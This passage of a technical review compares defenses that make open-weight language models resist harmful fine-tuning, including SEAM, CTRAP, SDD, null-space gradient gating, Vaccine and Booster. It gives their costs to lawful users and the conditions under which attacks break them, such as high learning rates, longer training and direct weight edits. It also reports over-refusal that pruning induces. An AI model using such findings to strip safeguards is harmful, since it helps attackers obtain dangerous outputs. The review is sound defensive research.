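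In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out the training examples that conflict most with safety only partly protects the safeguard. They tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, none of which had complied with more than about 6% of harmful requests before this training. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the models complied with 63% to 83%. After training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, they still complied with 53% to 55%. A different ranking method gave even less protection. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it.

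That conclusion may be too strong. Their main ranking appears to use only similarity to harmful gradients, the measure He and colleagues found unreliable, so the "least conflicting" examples may have conflicted more than their ranking indicated. The better ranking kept compliance at 3.8%, below the rate for random examples, though the two groups used different models and their results aren't directly comparable.

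Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied whole fine-tuning runs instead of single examples. They trained five Llama and Qwen models separately on maths problems and harmful answers, then compared the main directions in which the weights had moved. The directions from harmful training overlapped most with those from maths training. The researchers had expected them to overlap most with the changes that had originally made the model safe, since both affect safety.

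Some of that overlap might arise because both runs started from the same model. But when the researchers repeated the comparison on models tuned only for safety, the greatest overlap was between the maths training and the safety tuning, even though these had different starting points. They also fine-tuned models on maths mixed with harmful answers and removed the part of the update that lay along the main directions of the earlier safety training. This reduced both harmfulness and maths ability.

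These findings can be reconciled with those of Orgad and colleagues. Ponkshe and colleagues compared broad directions that each involve many weights, whereas Orgad and colleagues chose individual weights and excluded those important for ordinary tasks. A few thousand weights scattered through a layer could matter greatly for harmful answers without producing a distinct direction in the overall update. If so, a defense that blocks broad directions would interfere more with the clinic's fine-tuning than one that targets particular weights.

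### Direct measurements of the overlap

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) studied emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. It scored insecure training examples and closely matched secure code by how similar their gradients were to those of the model's harmful outputs. The probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one (the AUC, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.865 for Mistral but only 0.604 for Qwen.

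The gradients therefore carry information about which examples cause harm. But with an AUC of 0.604, the secure example would look more harmful than the insecure one in about 40% of pairs. A defense that acted on gradient similarity in that model would hinder a lot of harmless programming.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients of the user's task and of safety training point in opposing directions in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. This doesn't necessarily make harmful and benign updates hard to separate. The dot product of two unrelated gradients would also be negative about half the time, and in a model with billions of weights their cosine $c$ would usually be close to zero. How much blocking impedes fine-tuning depends on $c^2$, so resolving frequent conflicts could still have little effect if each is slight.

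The conflict may also be confined to parts of the model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures it for each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Each head's score is $(1 - c)/2$, where $c$ is now the cosine between that head's safety gradient and its general-ability gradient. The score is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. If only some heads have high scores, a defense could restrict those and leave the clinic free to train the rest. Researchers would need to measure such cosines for specific pairs of tasks, such as writing discharge notes and learning hazardous biology, to replace the assumed 0.6 in the worked example.

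### Separation at release need not last

A fine-tuning run moves the weights hundreds of times, and the gradients change along the way. After one step of benign training, the benign gradient becomes approximately

$$g_b - \eta H_b\, g_b$$

where $H_b$ is the Hessian of the benign loss. Even if $g_b$ starts at right angles to $g_h$, the second term can tilt it towards the harmful direction. Suppose that

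$$g_h = (1, 0), \qquad g_b = (0, 1), \qquad H_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \eta = 0.1$$

After one step, $g_b$ is $(0.05, 0.90)$. After ten steps it is about $(0.20, 0.40)$, and its cosine with the harmful gradient $g_h$ has risen from 0 to 0.45, even if $g_h$ has not changed. Blocking the harmful direction would not have reduced the clinic's first-order progress on the first step, but it would now reduce it by a fifth.

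*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that curvature steers ordinary fine-tuning into safety-sensitive directions in this way. It proves that, under three conditions on the geometry of the loss, the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so a run twice as long would do 16 times the damage. The result depends on those conditions. If the off-diagonal entries of $H_b$ in the example were zero, the gradients would stay at right angles throughout, so the speed at which separation fades in a real model has to be measured.

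Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models on Dolly for one pass with LoRA, then scored the models' responses to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1.

| Model | Unpruned | Pruned | Reduction from pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

The benefit of pruning survived fine-tuning almost intact in Llama but much less so in the largest Qwen model. This is surprising because separation before fine-tuning was clearer in larger Qwen models than in small ones. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion about size, but clean separation at release evidently doesn't guarantee that the separation will last. The test measured harmfulness, not how well the pruned models learned the Dolly tasks, so it doesn't show how trainable they are.

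BECON's protection also fades as harmful training continues. The defended model gave harmful answers to 1.0% of prompts after five passes over harmful data, 27.5% after 20 passes and 50.2% after 50. Raising the learning rate fivefold also increased the share of harmful answers, from 1.0% to 34.3%. The plateau covers only the region around the released weights, so training can move the model out of it with enough passes or a high enough learning rate.

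### Refusal is easier to separate than knowledge

The results in favor of separability mostly concern whether a model will produce a harmful answer, not whether it has the knowledge to do so. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Most of the knowledge evidently stayed in the weights, because fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. However, a judge model rated the restored answers less useful to a malicious user than those of unpruned models.

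The researchers then tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, by pruning the weights that mattered most for trivia questions. But the model's ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to its factual accuracy, probably because facts depend on weights that the model uses for many other things. Refusal was much more localized. Pruning the relevant weights in only five to seven consecutive layers disabled it about as well as pruning them throughout the model.

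A defense that protects refusal is therefore more likely to be selective than one that withholds knowledge. In virology, for example, vaccine developers and people planning an attack both need to know how a virus enters a cell, how it spreads and how laboratories grow it. Training a model on a textbook that teaches these facts produces the same gradients whatever the person training it intends. TAR's biosecurity training had this problem because its forget set consisted largely of ordinary biology.

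Many skills, such as planning an experiment, finding a fault in a program and giving instructions in the right order, are useful for both harmful and harmless purposes, which makes them hard to divide. A defense could suppress only the last few facts that make a plan dangerous, but the model could still help with most of the preparation. Suppressing the general skills instead would make the model noticeably worse for almost every user.

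Even a defense aimed only at harmful answers can change how a model responds to harmless questions on related subjects. Orgad and colleagues asked their models harmless questions about personal finance, where developers also train models to refuse some requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 2.3% of the questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The two Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but often apologized first. In a hospital, such questions would include ones about lethal doses and dangerous infections, which doctors have good reason to ask.

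## Methods that block or punish only harmful updates

Some developers try to use the difference between harmful and harmless gradients to stop attackers without hindering other users. SEAM, CTRAP and SDD allow harmful training but make it ruin the model, while a null-space method discards the gradients of harmful examples. Models defended with the first three methods performed well after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Few studies have tested lawful data that look harmful, which hospitals, content moderators and security teachers may have plenty of.

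### How SEAM makes harmful training destructive

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, designed SEAM to make harmful and benign gradients point in opposing directions. With $g_h$ and $g_b$ again standing for the two gradients, SEAM minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

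The self-destructive term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so lowering it towards −1 makes them point in opposite directions. The unlearning term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps, and each extra step does more damage. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse the same harmful prompts, using refusals written by GPT-4o. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.01.

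Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8, an invented figure. One small step on harmful data changes the benign loss by

$$-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b = 0.8\,\eta$$

At $\eta = 0.01$, the harmful loss falls by 0.010 and the benign loss rises by 0.008. If the gradients stayed the same, a hundred such steps would raise the benign loss by 0.8. That would cut the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token by more than half.

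The dot product is the same in either order, so a step on benign data also raises the harmful loss by 0.008. To first order, ordinary fine-tuning should therefore strengthen a SEAM model's safeguard. SEAM also leaves the clinic's update intact, whereas blocking the harmful direction would leave the clinic only 36% of its first-order progress at this cosine. All of this assumes that the clinic's gradient resembles the benign gradient SEAM trained with.

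Lowering the cosine by gradient descent requires knowing how each gradient changes as the weights move, which is what the Hessian describes. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the Hessian has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to compute. Fortunately, SEAM only needs the Hessian's product with one vector for each dataset:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \frac{H_h \delta_h}{\lVert g_h \rVert} + \frac{H_b \delta_b}{\lVert g_b \rVert}, \qquad \delta_h = \bar g_b - c\,\bar g_h, \quad \delta_b = \bar g_h - c\,\bar g_b$$

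The bars mark gradients scaled to length 1, and $c$ is their cosine. To estimate the first product, SEAM moves the weights slightly along $\delta_h$ and computes the harmful gradient again:

$$H_h \delta_h \approx \frac{g_h(\theta + \epsilon\,\delta_h) - g_h(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

It does the same with the benign gradient, so each update needs two extra gradients and no Hessian. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, but rounding errors make the difference unreliable if $\epsilon$ is too small. A value of 0.001 worked well. At 0.000001, or at 0.01 and above, either the model lost general ability or the trap became weaker.

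### What SEAM costs an ordinary user

The training data were 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm, and 4,000 benign examples from Alpaca. Training took 500 steps. Most experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat, and the table gives its scores. The first row is the average score on four general benchmarks before any fine-tuning. Each other row gives the score after fine-tuning on the kind of task listed.

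| Test | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| SST2 (judging sentiment) | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| AGNEWS (sorting news stories) | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 40.4 | 43.7 |

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the SEAM model and the undefended model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The SEAM model scored 51.8% in medical subjects, compared with 51.2% for the undefended one. It was also slightly ahead in law and politics, but 1.4 points behind in maths and logic. These results are encouraging for medical uses, but like those of most trainability tests, they include only final scores. The researchers compared SEAM with rival defenses on resistance and general ability, but not on learning new tasks.

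The capability loss was larger on newer models. General ability fell by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5 3B, 2.6 on Qwen2.5 7B, 3.8 on Llama 3.2 3B and 6.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The tests on these four models measured harmfulness and general ability, but not how well the models learned permitted tasks. A clinic choosing among recent models would therefore have to rely on fine-tuning results from the oldest model, which lost almost no general ability with SEAM.

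Harmful training did set off the trap. The next table shows results for Llama 2 7B after 250 training steps on 1,000 harmful examples. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 100, and a general score of about 25 is close to what guessing would produce.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
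| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Removing one loss term at a time confirmed that the cosine term causes the damage. Without it, harmful training left general ability largely intact. Without the refusal term, the model scored close to chance before any attack. However, SEAM protects only against gradient training. An attack that edits the weights directly succeeded 98% of the time, about as often as on the undefended model, although extra training on varied refusals cut this to 36%.

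SEAM uses benign data to represent everything its users might want to do, so the choice of Alpaca could matter a lot. Wang and colleagues tried 4,000 maths problems from MathQA instead, and harmful training at the five learning rates still reduced general ability to between 25.4 and 47.1. They conclude that the choice of benign dataset is not critical. That seems right for resistance, since harmful training also destroyed abilities unrelated to maths. But they didn't test whether the MathQA version could still learn other permitted tasks, which matters to users whose data resemble neither MathQA nor Alpaca.

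### CTRAP and SDD

CTRAP aims for a particular kind of collapse, in which the model repeats the word "error" whatever the prompt. During safety training, the method simulates one harmful step and rewards the model for being close to collapse afterwards:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta, D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta, D_{\text{harm}}),\, D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

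The collapse loss is low when the model predicts "error" at every position in ordinary conversations. CTRAP computes this loss only after the simulated step, so the released model can still write normally.

*CTRAP* also reports fine-tuning accuracy for several rival defenses, averaged over Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model was fine-tuned with LoRA on 500 examples per task. Of these defenses, NPO is an unlearning method, while Vaccine and Booster train the model's safety behavior to withstand simulated disturbances.

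| Defense | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 93.0 | 85.6 | 40.7 |
| CTRAP | 93.7 | 84.9 | 40.7 |
| NPO | 92.5 | 85.7 | 44.5 |
| Booster | 92.9 | 85.6 | 43.7 |
| RepNoise | 91.6 | 85.9 | 41.1 |
| Vaccine | 90.6 | 85.5 | 36.1 |

CTRAP's GSM8K score fell by 3 points on Qwen and rose by 3 points on Gemma, a difference its average does not show. The models were better at maths with NPO or Booster, but less resistant to harmful training. After training on 500 harmful examples, the Gemma model with CTRAP gave harmful responses to 11.3% of test prompts, compared with 61.0% for NPO and 66.9% for Booster. CTRAP was less effective on Llama 2, where the figure was 30.7%.

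The researchers also plot the collapse loss during training. It stays steady on benign data, and they take this as a sign that the trap stays inactive. Yet they report that the loss rises during harmful training, when by their own definition it should fall as the model collapses. The final scores are therefore better evidence than the curves that the trap stays inactive on benign data.

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains models in the ordinary way, without a simulated attack, on about 8,000 harmful prompts paired with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with bullying might be paired with a short biography of J.K. Rowling. The idea is that harmful fine-tuning has to make these good answers less likely, which will reduce the model's general ability. The paper's proof shows only that this decline can happen under some conditions, so evidence that SDD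 works has to come from the experiments.

In those experiments, the SDD version of Llama 2 7B Chat scored 47.0% on MMLU, slightly above the original's 46.4%. It scored 49.1% after benign fine-tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and 29.3% after harmful fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues don't report the original model's score after the same benign fine-tuning, so the SDD model's gain of about 2 points could be smaller than the original's would have been.

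SDD also affects people who never fine-tune the model. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose might get a confident but irrelevant answer because the question resembles a harmful prompt. Chen and colleagues made a less misleading version that gives a refusal before the irrelevant answer.

### Blocking the gradient of harmful examples

The null-space method tries to prevent harmful examples from having any effect on training, rather than punishing harmful training. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assume that the developer can protect a small part of the released model so that users can't remove or bypass it, while most of the weights stay trainable. They sketch one way to do this, merging the protected part with the computation next to it, but describe that work as preliminary. If users can change every part of the model, as with a normal open-weight release, the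 method offers little protection against an attacker willing to remove the protected part.

The developer begins with the hidden states that harmful question-and-answer pairs produce after the model's last layer, and looks for directions those hidden states barely use. A fixed matrix $W$ keeps only the part of a hidden state $h$ that lies along these directions. For harmful text $hW$ is close to zero, which is where the term "null space" comes from. The added cubic layer then computes

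$$O(h) = (h W h^\top)\, h$$

It is cubic because $h$ appears three times. Every term in the layer's gradient contains $hW$ or $hW^\top$, so for harmful text the gradient almost vanishes before it reaches the layers below.

For example, let $W = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$. A harmful hidden state of $(1, 0.01)$ has almost nothing along the second axis, so the layer shrinks it by a factor of 10,000. A harmless state of $(0.6, 0.8)$ shrinks only to 0.64 of its length. Since shrinking would ruin the model's output, a second component, the inverse adapter, computes the scaling factor and divides by it. On 500 harmless examples, the restored model's top-ranked next token always matched the original's.

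There is a catch, which is that the inverse adapter undoes more than the shrinking. Together, the two components return $h$ unchanged, so by the chain rule their combined gradient should also pass through unchanged wherever the inverse exists. The method therefore relies on an explicit gate. It computes the ratio

$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

and sets the gradient to zero whenever the ratio is at or below a threshold. The two example states have ratios of about 0.01 and 0.8, so a threshold of 0.1 would block the harmful one and let the other through.

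In the strictest setting, Huang and colleagues set the threshold at the highest ratio among the developer's own harmful examples, so that the gate blocked all of them. Training on those examples then left the rate of harmful answers unchanged, as expected, since no gradient got through. With thresholds built from two small sets of harmful requests, all safe examples passed for both Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. With thresholds built from BeaverTails, only 79% passed for Qwen and 69% for Llama.

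The researchers also trained the models on Alpaca for four epochs to see whether benign training would destroy the separation. The ratios shifted early and then settled. With a threshold that blocked 95% of harmful examples, at least 95% of safe examples passed in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and more than 75% passed in the sixth. But the plots use a threshold retuned at every checkpoint, while a released model would have to keep its original threshold.

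A separate test on Qwen kept the threshold fixed. According to the appendix, the training data were benign but unlike the calibration data. The main text, however, suggests that the training data included some unfamiliar harmful examples.

| Learning rate | Safe examples that passed | Harmful examples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 79% | 100% |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78% | 100% |
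| $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 59% | 100% |
| $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 100% | 0% |

At the middle rate, the gate blocked more and more safe examples as training went on. At the highest rate, it stopped working entirely, so a user with no bad intentions could disable the safeguard by choosing that rate.

Covering more kinds of harm also blocks more safe examples. An exact null space exists for at most 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset, because the hidden states of a larger set span the whole space. An approximate null space built from about 200 harmful BeaverTails examples blocked 95% of them and let all safe examples through. With 500, only a little over 60% of safe examples passed.

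### When lawful data look harmful

Lawful training data can resemble harmful data. Examples include abusive posts that a moderator uses to train a model to label abuse, a clinician's records of overdoses, and a teacher's lessons on how computer attacks work. This resemblance affects different defenses in different ways.

SEAM responds to gradients, which in most fine-tuning come from the answers the model learns to write. The moderator's answers are labels such as "harassment", so their gradients may have little in common with those of harmful answers. The teacher's explanations, however, could be worded almost identically to harmful answers. With SDD, the teacher would, much like an attacker, be training the model to answer dangerous-sounding questions directly instead of changing the subject. The null-space gate responds to hidden states, which also reflect the prompt, so it might discard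 the moderator's examples because they contain abusive posts, even though the labels are harmless.

How much sensitive material a dataset can contain before SEAM does damage depends on the gradients. Suppose that a share $p$ of a user's examples produces the harmful gradient and the rest produce the benign one, with a cosine of −0.8 and equal lengths. One step then changes the loss on ordinary text by

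$$-\eta\left[(1 - p) - 0.8\,p\right] = -\eta\,(1 - 1.8\,p)$$

General ability improves if $p$ is below about 56%. If the harmful gradient is five times as long, the limit falls to 20%. The harmful gradient may well be longer in practice, because SEAM's unlearning term is designed to raise the loss on harmful answers. A general hospital where one record in 20 concerns poisoning would be below both limits, but a poison centre or a security course might not be.

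The trap also reacts to subjects left out of its training. Wang and colleagues built a SEAM model with half of the BeaverTails categories and then trained it on harmful examples from the other half. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, general ability fell to 33.7, compared with 25.8 for the model built with all the categories. This helps SEAM meet the generalization condition, but it also means that a user can't rule out a false trigger just because a subject isn't on the developer's list of harms. The weaker reaction to unfamiliar categories suggests that lawful data would have less effect if they were less similar to the harmful set, though nobody has measured this.

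Wang and colleagues ran one direct test, fine-tuning a SEAM model on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They trained for three passes with LoRA, which makes false triggers hard to detect because it barely sets off the trap even with openly harmful data. After LoRA training on 10,000 harmful examples, the model's general ability score was still between 43.6 and 48.6, depending on the settings, compared with 50.8 before. A good result on OR-Bench would therefore be weak evidence about what happens when a user updates all the weights.

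*CTRAP* tested sentiment, news and maths, and Chen and colleagues used general conversations, so neither tested sensitive but lawful data. The null-space results come closer because they include safe examples from BeaverTails, which Huang and colleagues note are harder to separate from harmful ones than Alpaca examples are. In their BeaverTails setting, the gate blocked 21% to 31% of safe examples before further training, which is already a high rate of false alarms, and further training raises it.

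He et al. found that harmless lists and maths problems can weaken refusal as much as openly harmful examples do, which suggests that the form of the data matters as well as its subject. SEAM's two largest losses after fine-tuning were both in maths, at 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 in maths and logic. Losses this small could be due to chance, but they are worth checking with longer training.

### Whether collapse is worse than slow learning

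For most users, a defense that rarely makes the model collapse is better than one that slows all training. SpecDef stops every clinic from fine-tuning, while SEAM's results suggest that a clinic with ordinary notes would hardly notice SEAM's defense. SEAM instead harms a smaller group of people with sensitive data, and for them a collapse is probably worse than slow training.

A user whose model is learning slowly can see the loss falling and decide whether to run more steps. After a false trigger, more steps only do more damage, and lowering the learning rate may only delay the collapse. In Wang and colleagues' tests with harmful data, a SEAM model trained at $10^{-6}$, a twentieth of the lowest rate in the table, still collapsed by 50,000 steps. A collapsed model is also very hard to repair. Fifty passes over 10,000 benign examples raised one model's general ability score only from 24.5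 to 25.5. An honest user can return to the original download and lose only one training run and its cost, but the next run on the same data would probably end the same way.

Partial collapse is more dangerous than complete collapse because it is harder to notice. A hospital would not deploy a model that repeats "error". At the second-lowest learning rate in the attack table, however, the SEAM model lost about 8 points of general ability without collapsing completely. If a clinic's poisoning records had the same effect, the model might still write notes in the right format but have lost some medical knowledge, and a test on discharge notes alone could miss the loss. The null-space gate has a similar problem because it drops examples without warning. A clinic could train on all its records, see a reasonable average score, and never find out that the gate had dropped most of the overdose cases.

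Developers could detect much of this before release by fine-tuning all the weights on lawful medical, moderation and security data, at learning rates where harmful data cause a collapse. They would need to measure general ability as well as performance on the new task, and compare the results with an undefended model's. Users could partly protect themselves by rerunning a general benchmark after every fine-tuning run, which takes little compute compared with the training.

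## Defenses applied before release that aim to keep downstream accuracy

Vaccine, T-Vaccine, Booster and Antibody try to make a model's refusals survive some harmful training while still letting users fine-tune it to normal accuracy on their own tasks. The studies behind them report both harmfulness and downstream accuracy (accuracy on the user's task after fine-tuning). However, their developers mostly had in mind cases where the company that made the model also runs the fine-tuning, rather than open-weight release.

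### Fine-tuning services and open weights

In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model on them and hosts the result. The provider can protect the model before, during or after this training. Lisa, for example, alternates between the customer's data and safety data during training. An open-weight developer can act only before release, since an attacker fine-tuning the model would leave out a defense like Lisa.

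Fine-tuning services benefit from defenses applied before fine-tuning because they can run them once instead of for every customer. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) needed 1.86 hours of safety training instead of 0.54, but added no time to later fine-tuning. These methods therefore also suit open releases, though they were mostly not designed for them. They may be weaker than defenses applied later. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models defended in advance could still learn harmful knowledge within a few fine-tuning steps, so it repairs models after fine-tuning instead.

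*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues) treats harmful fine-tuning through a service and on downloaded weights as the same problem, but a defense can more easily pass a test designed for a service. Such a test usually mixes a small share of harmful examples into the data for an ordinary task, often 10% of 1,000 examples, because a provider might notice a larger share. Someone with the weights can train on only harmful examples. They can also change the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, which the provider chooses in a service. The clinic's data should contain no harmful examples, so its case is milder than the usual test.

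### Vaccine and T-Vaccine

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the hidden states a model produces for its own safety examples. The larger the harmful share, the larger the shift. They suspected that this drift makes the model forget its refusals, so Vaccine trains the model to refuse even when its hidden states move in the worst possible direction:

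$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho}\; \mathcal{L}(w, \epsilon)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on refusals to harmful prompts, $w$ stands for the weights, and $\epsilon$ is a shift added to the hidden states at every layer, with total size at most $\rho$. Each update takes two passes through the model. The first finds the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states $e_l$ of each layer $l$, which gives the shift

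$$\epsilon_l = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_{e_l} \mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L} \rVert}$$

The second pass adds the shift and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses. Safety training takes about twice as long as usual.

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 14.6% of malicious prompts when only about the first 20 of its 32 layers had been shifted, compared with 23.8% when all of them had. The paper's method, T-Vaccine, measures the size of the gradient of the loss on harmful answers at each layer. At each update it picks eight layers at random, favoring those with large gradients, and freezes the rest. This cuts the memory the developer needs for safety training from 34 to 23 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card, but the clinic's fine-tuning takes as much memory as before.

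### Booster's penalty on harmful progress

Booster works on the weights instead of the hidden states. During safety training it simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalizes the amount by which that step lowers the loss on harmful answers:

$$\min_{w}\; f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\, \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert}\right)\right]$$

$f$ is the loss on refusals, and $h$ is the loss on harmful answers. The simulated step has length $\alpha = 0.1$, and the penalty has weight $\lambda = 5$.

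Suppose one candidate model has a refusal loss of 0.10, and the simulated step lowers its harmful loss from 3.00 to 2.60. Its objective is

$$0.10 + 5 \times 0.40 = 2.10$$

A second candidate has a refusal loss of 0.30, and the step lowers its harmful loss from 2.00 to 1.95, which gives

$$0.30 + 5 \times 0.05 = 0.55$$

Booster trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning makes less progress on it, even if the model then starts closer to giving harmful answers and fits its refusal examples less well. In experiments, Booster's model began fine-tuning with a lower loss on harmful data than an ordinary safety-trained model, but its loss fell more slowly and was the higher of the two after 2,000 steps.

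For a short step, the drop in harmful loss is roughly $\alpha \lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert$, so Booster in effect shrinks the harmful gradient, much as BECON's plateau does. Huang and colleagues first tried raising the harmful loss after the simulated step, which is closer to TAR, but the model tended to collapse into repeating one word.

The table compares each defense with ordinary alignment (plain training on refusals), using results from the study that introduced the defense. Every row uses Llama 2 7B and 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 10% of them harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flags. All other figures in the table are also percentages.

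| Defense and task | Ordinary: harmful score | Ordinary: accuracy | Defended: harmful score | Defended: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, SST2 | 55.2 | 94.4 | 48.2 | 93.8 |
| T-Vaccine, SST2 | 30.9 | 95.0 | 15.0 | 92.4 |
| T-Vaccine, GSM8K | 69.7 | 17.6 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| Booster, SST2 | 33.7 | 93.1 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| Booster, GSM8K | 23.2 | 16.1 | 9.5 | 18.1 |

The harmful scores can be compared only within a row. Ordinary alignment gave 69.7% in one GSM8K test and 23.2% in the other, although the attacks appear nearly the same. The scores differ probably partly because one study trained on 2,000 refusals and the other on 5,000.

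T-Vaccine reduced the model's maths accuracy by a fifth. Liu and colleagues say accuracy stayed at the same level, which is true compared with Vaccine but not with ordinary alignment. Accuracy was also lower when the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful, at 91.4% on SST2 compared with 94.2% for ordinary alignment. In the original Vaccine tests on harmless data, accuracy was 92.6% with Vaccine and 94.2% with ordinary alignment.

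Booster seems to preserve downstream accuracy and even improve it, but some of that gain probably comes from a weak baseline. The baseline was a pretrained Llama 2 that had gone through 20 passes of safety training on 5,000 refusals, with no everyday instructions mixed in. Huang and colleagues suspect that it had also learned to refuse harmless questions. After fine-tuning on purely harmless SST2 data, it reached only 81.5% accuracy, against 92.9% for Booster, while the equivalent baseline in the T-Vaccine study reached 94.2%. A well-trained chat model has less over-refusal to repair, so Booster may not improve accuracy for someone who fine-tunes it.

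Among newer models, Booster lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 59.5% to 58.4% and raised Qwen2 7B's from 66.8% to 70.0%, with harmful scores under 5% for both. Its protection was much weaker on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. After 100 passes over 700 examples, the harmful score was 36.7%, compared with 40.7% for ordinary alignment. The protection also weakened with more data, and the harmful score reached 50.9% with 2,500 SST2 examples, 250 of them harmful.

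### What a sentiment test can reveal

The Vaccine model correctly labeled only 17.6% of SST2's film-review sentences as positive or negative before any task training, and 93.8% afterwards. Guessing would score about 50%, so at first the model was mostly failing to reply with one of the two permitted words. Llama 2 could very likely judge sentiment already, and much of what it learned was to answer in one word. A defense could obstruct a good deal of learning and still let the model learn that answer format.

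The training is also long enough that even a model that learns slowly could finish learning the task. Twenty passes over 1,000 examples, at ten per step, make 2,000 steps, over ten times as many as one pass over Aarau's back-pain cases. With 500 test sentences, as in the Vaccine study, each score has a standard error of about one point from chance alone.

Severe damage can still show up in SST2 accuracy. When Huang and colleagues replaced Vaccine's calculated shifts with random ones, accuracy fell to 69.6% at a moderate strength and 46.6% at the highest.

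Their tests with different amounts of data even contain a hint about learning speed. These runs used 5% harmful data.

| Fine-tuning examples | Ordinary alignment: SST2 accuracy | Vaccine: SST2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| 1,000 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| 1,500 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| 2,000 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| 2,500 | 95.8 | 95.2 |

The Vaccine model needed 1,000 examples to match the ordinary model's result with 500. Since the number of passes stayed the same, it also needed twice as many steps, a slowdown ratio $R$ of about 2 at that target. The gaps between the two models are close to the noise, so this is weak evidence for the exact ratio, but all five gaps are in the same direction. Vaccine seems to delay learning more than it limits how much the model learns, and a clinic that can run only one pass would notice the delay.

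GSM8K is a better test of adaptability because the model has to write out several steps of working, and the Vaccine model started at only 2.2% accuracy. After training on 5,000 examples, a model with no safety training reached 27.8%, one with ordinary alignment 23.4% and the Vaccine model 22.4%. Ordinary alignment, which trained the model only on refusals, therefore lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, and Vaccine lowered it by one more. The stated default for these runs is 10% harmful data, although the SST2 figures in the same comparison match the 5% runs.

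### Why insensitivity is hard to confine

Vaccine makes a model resist change by making its output depend less on small movements of its hidden states. For a small $\rho$, the worst-case loss it minimizes is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(w) + \rho\,\lVert \nabla_e \mathcal{L}(w) \rVert$$

The second term rewards the model for being insensitive, but fine-tuning, including the clinic's, works by moving hidden states until the output changes.

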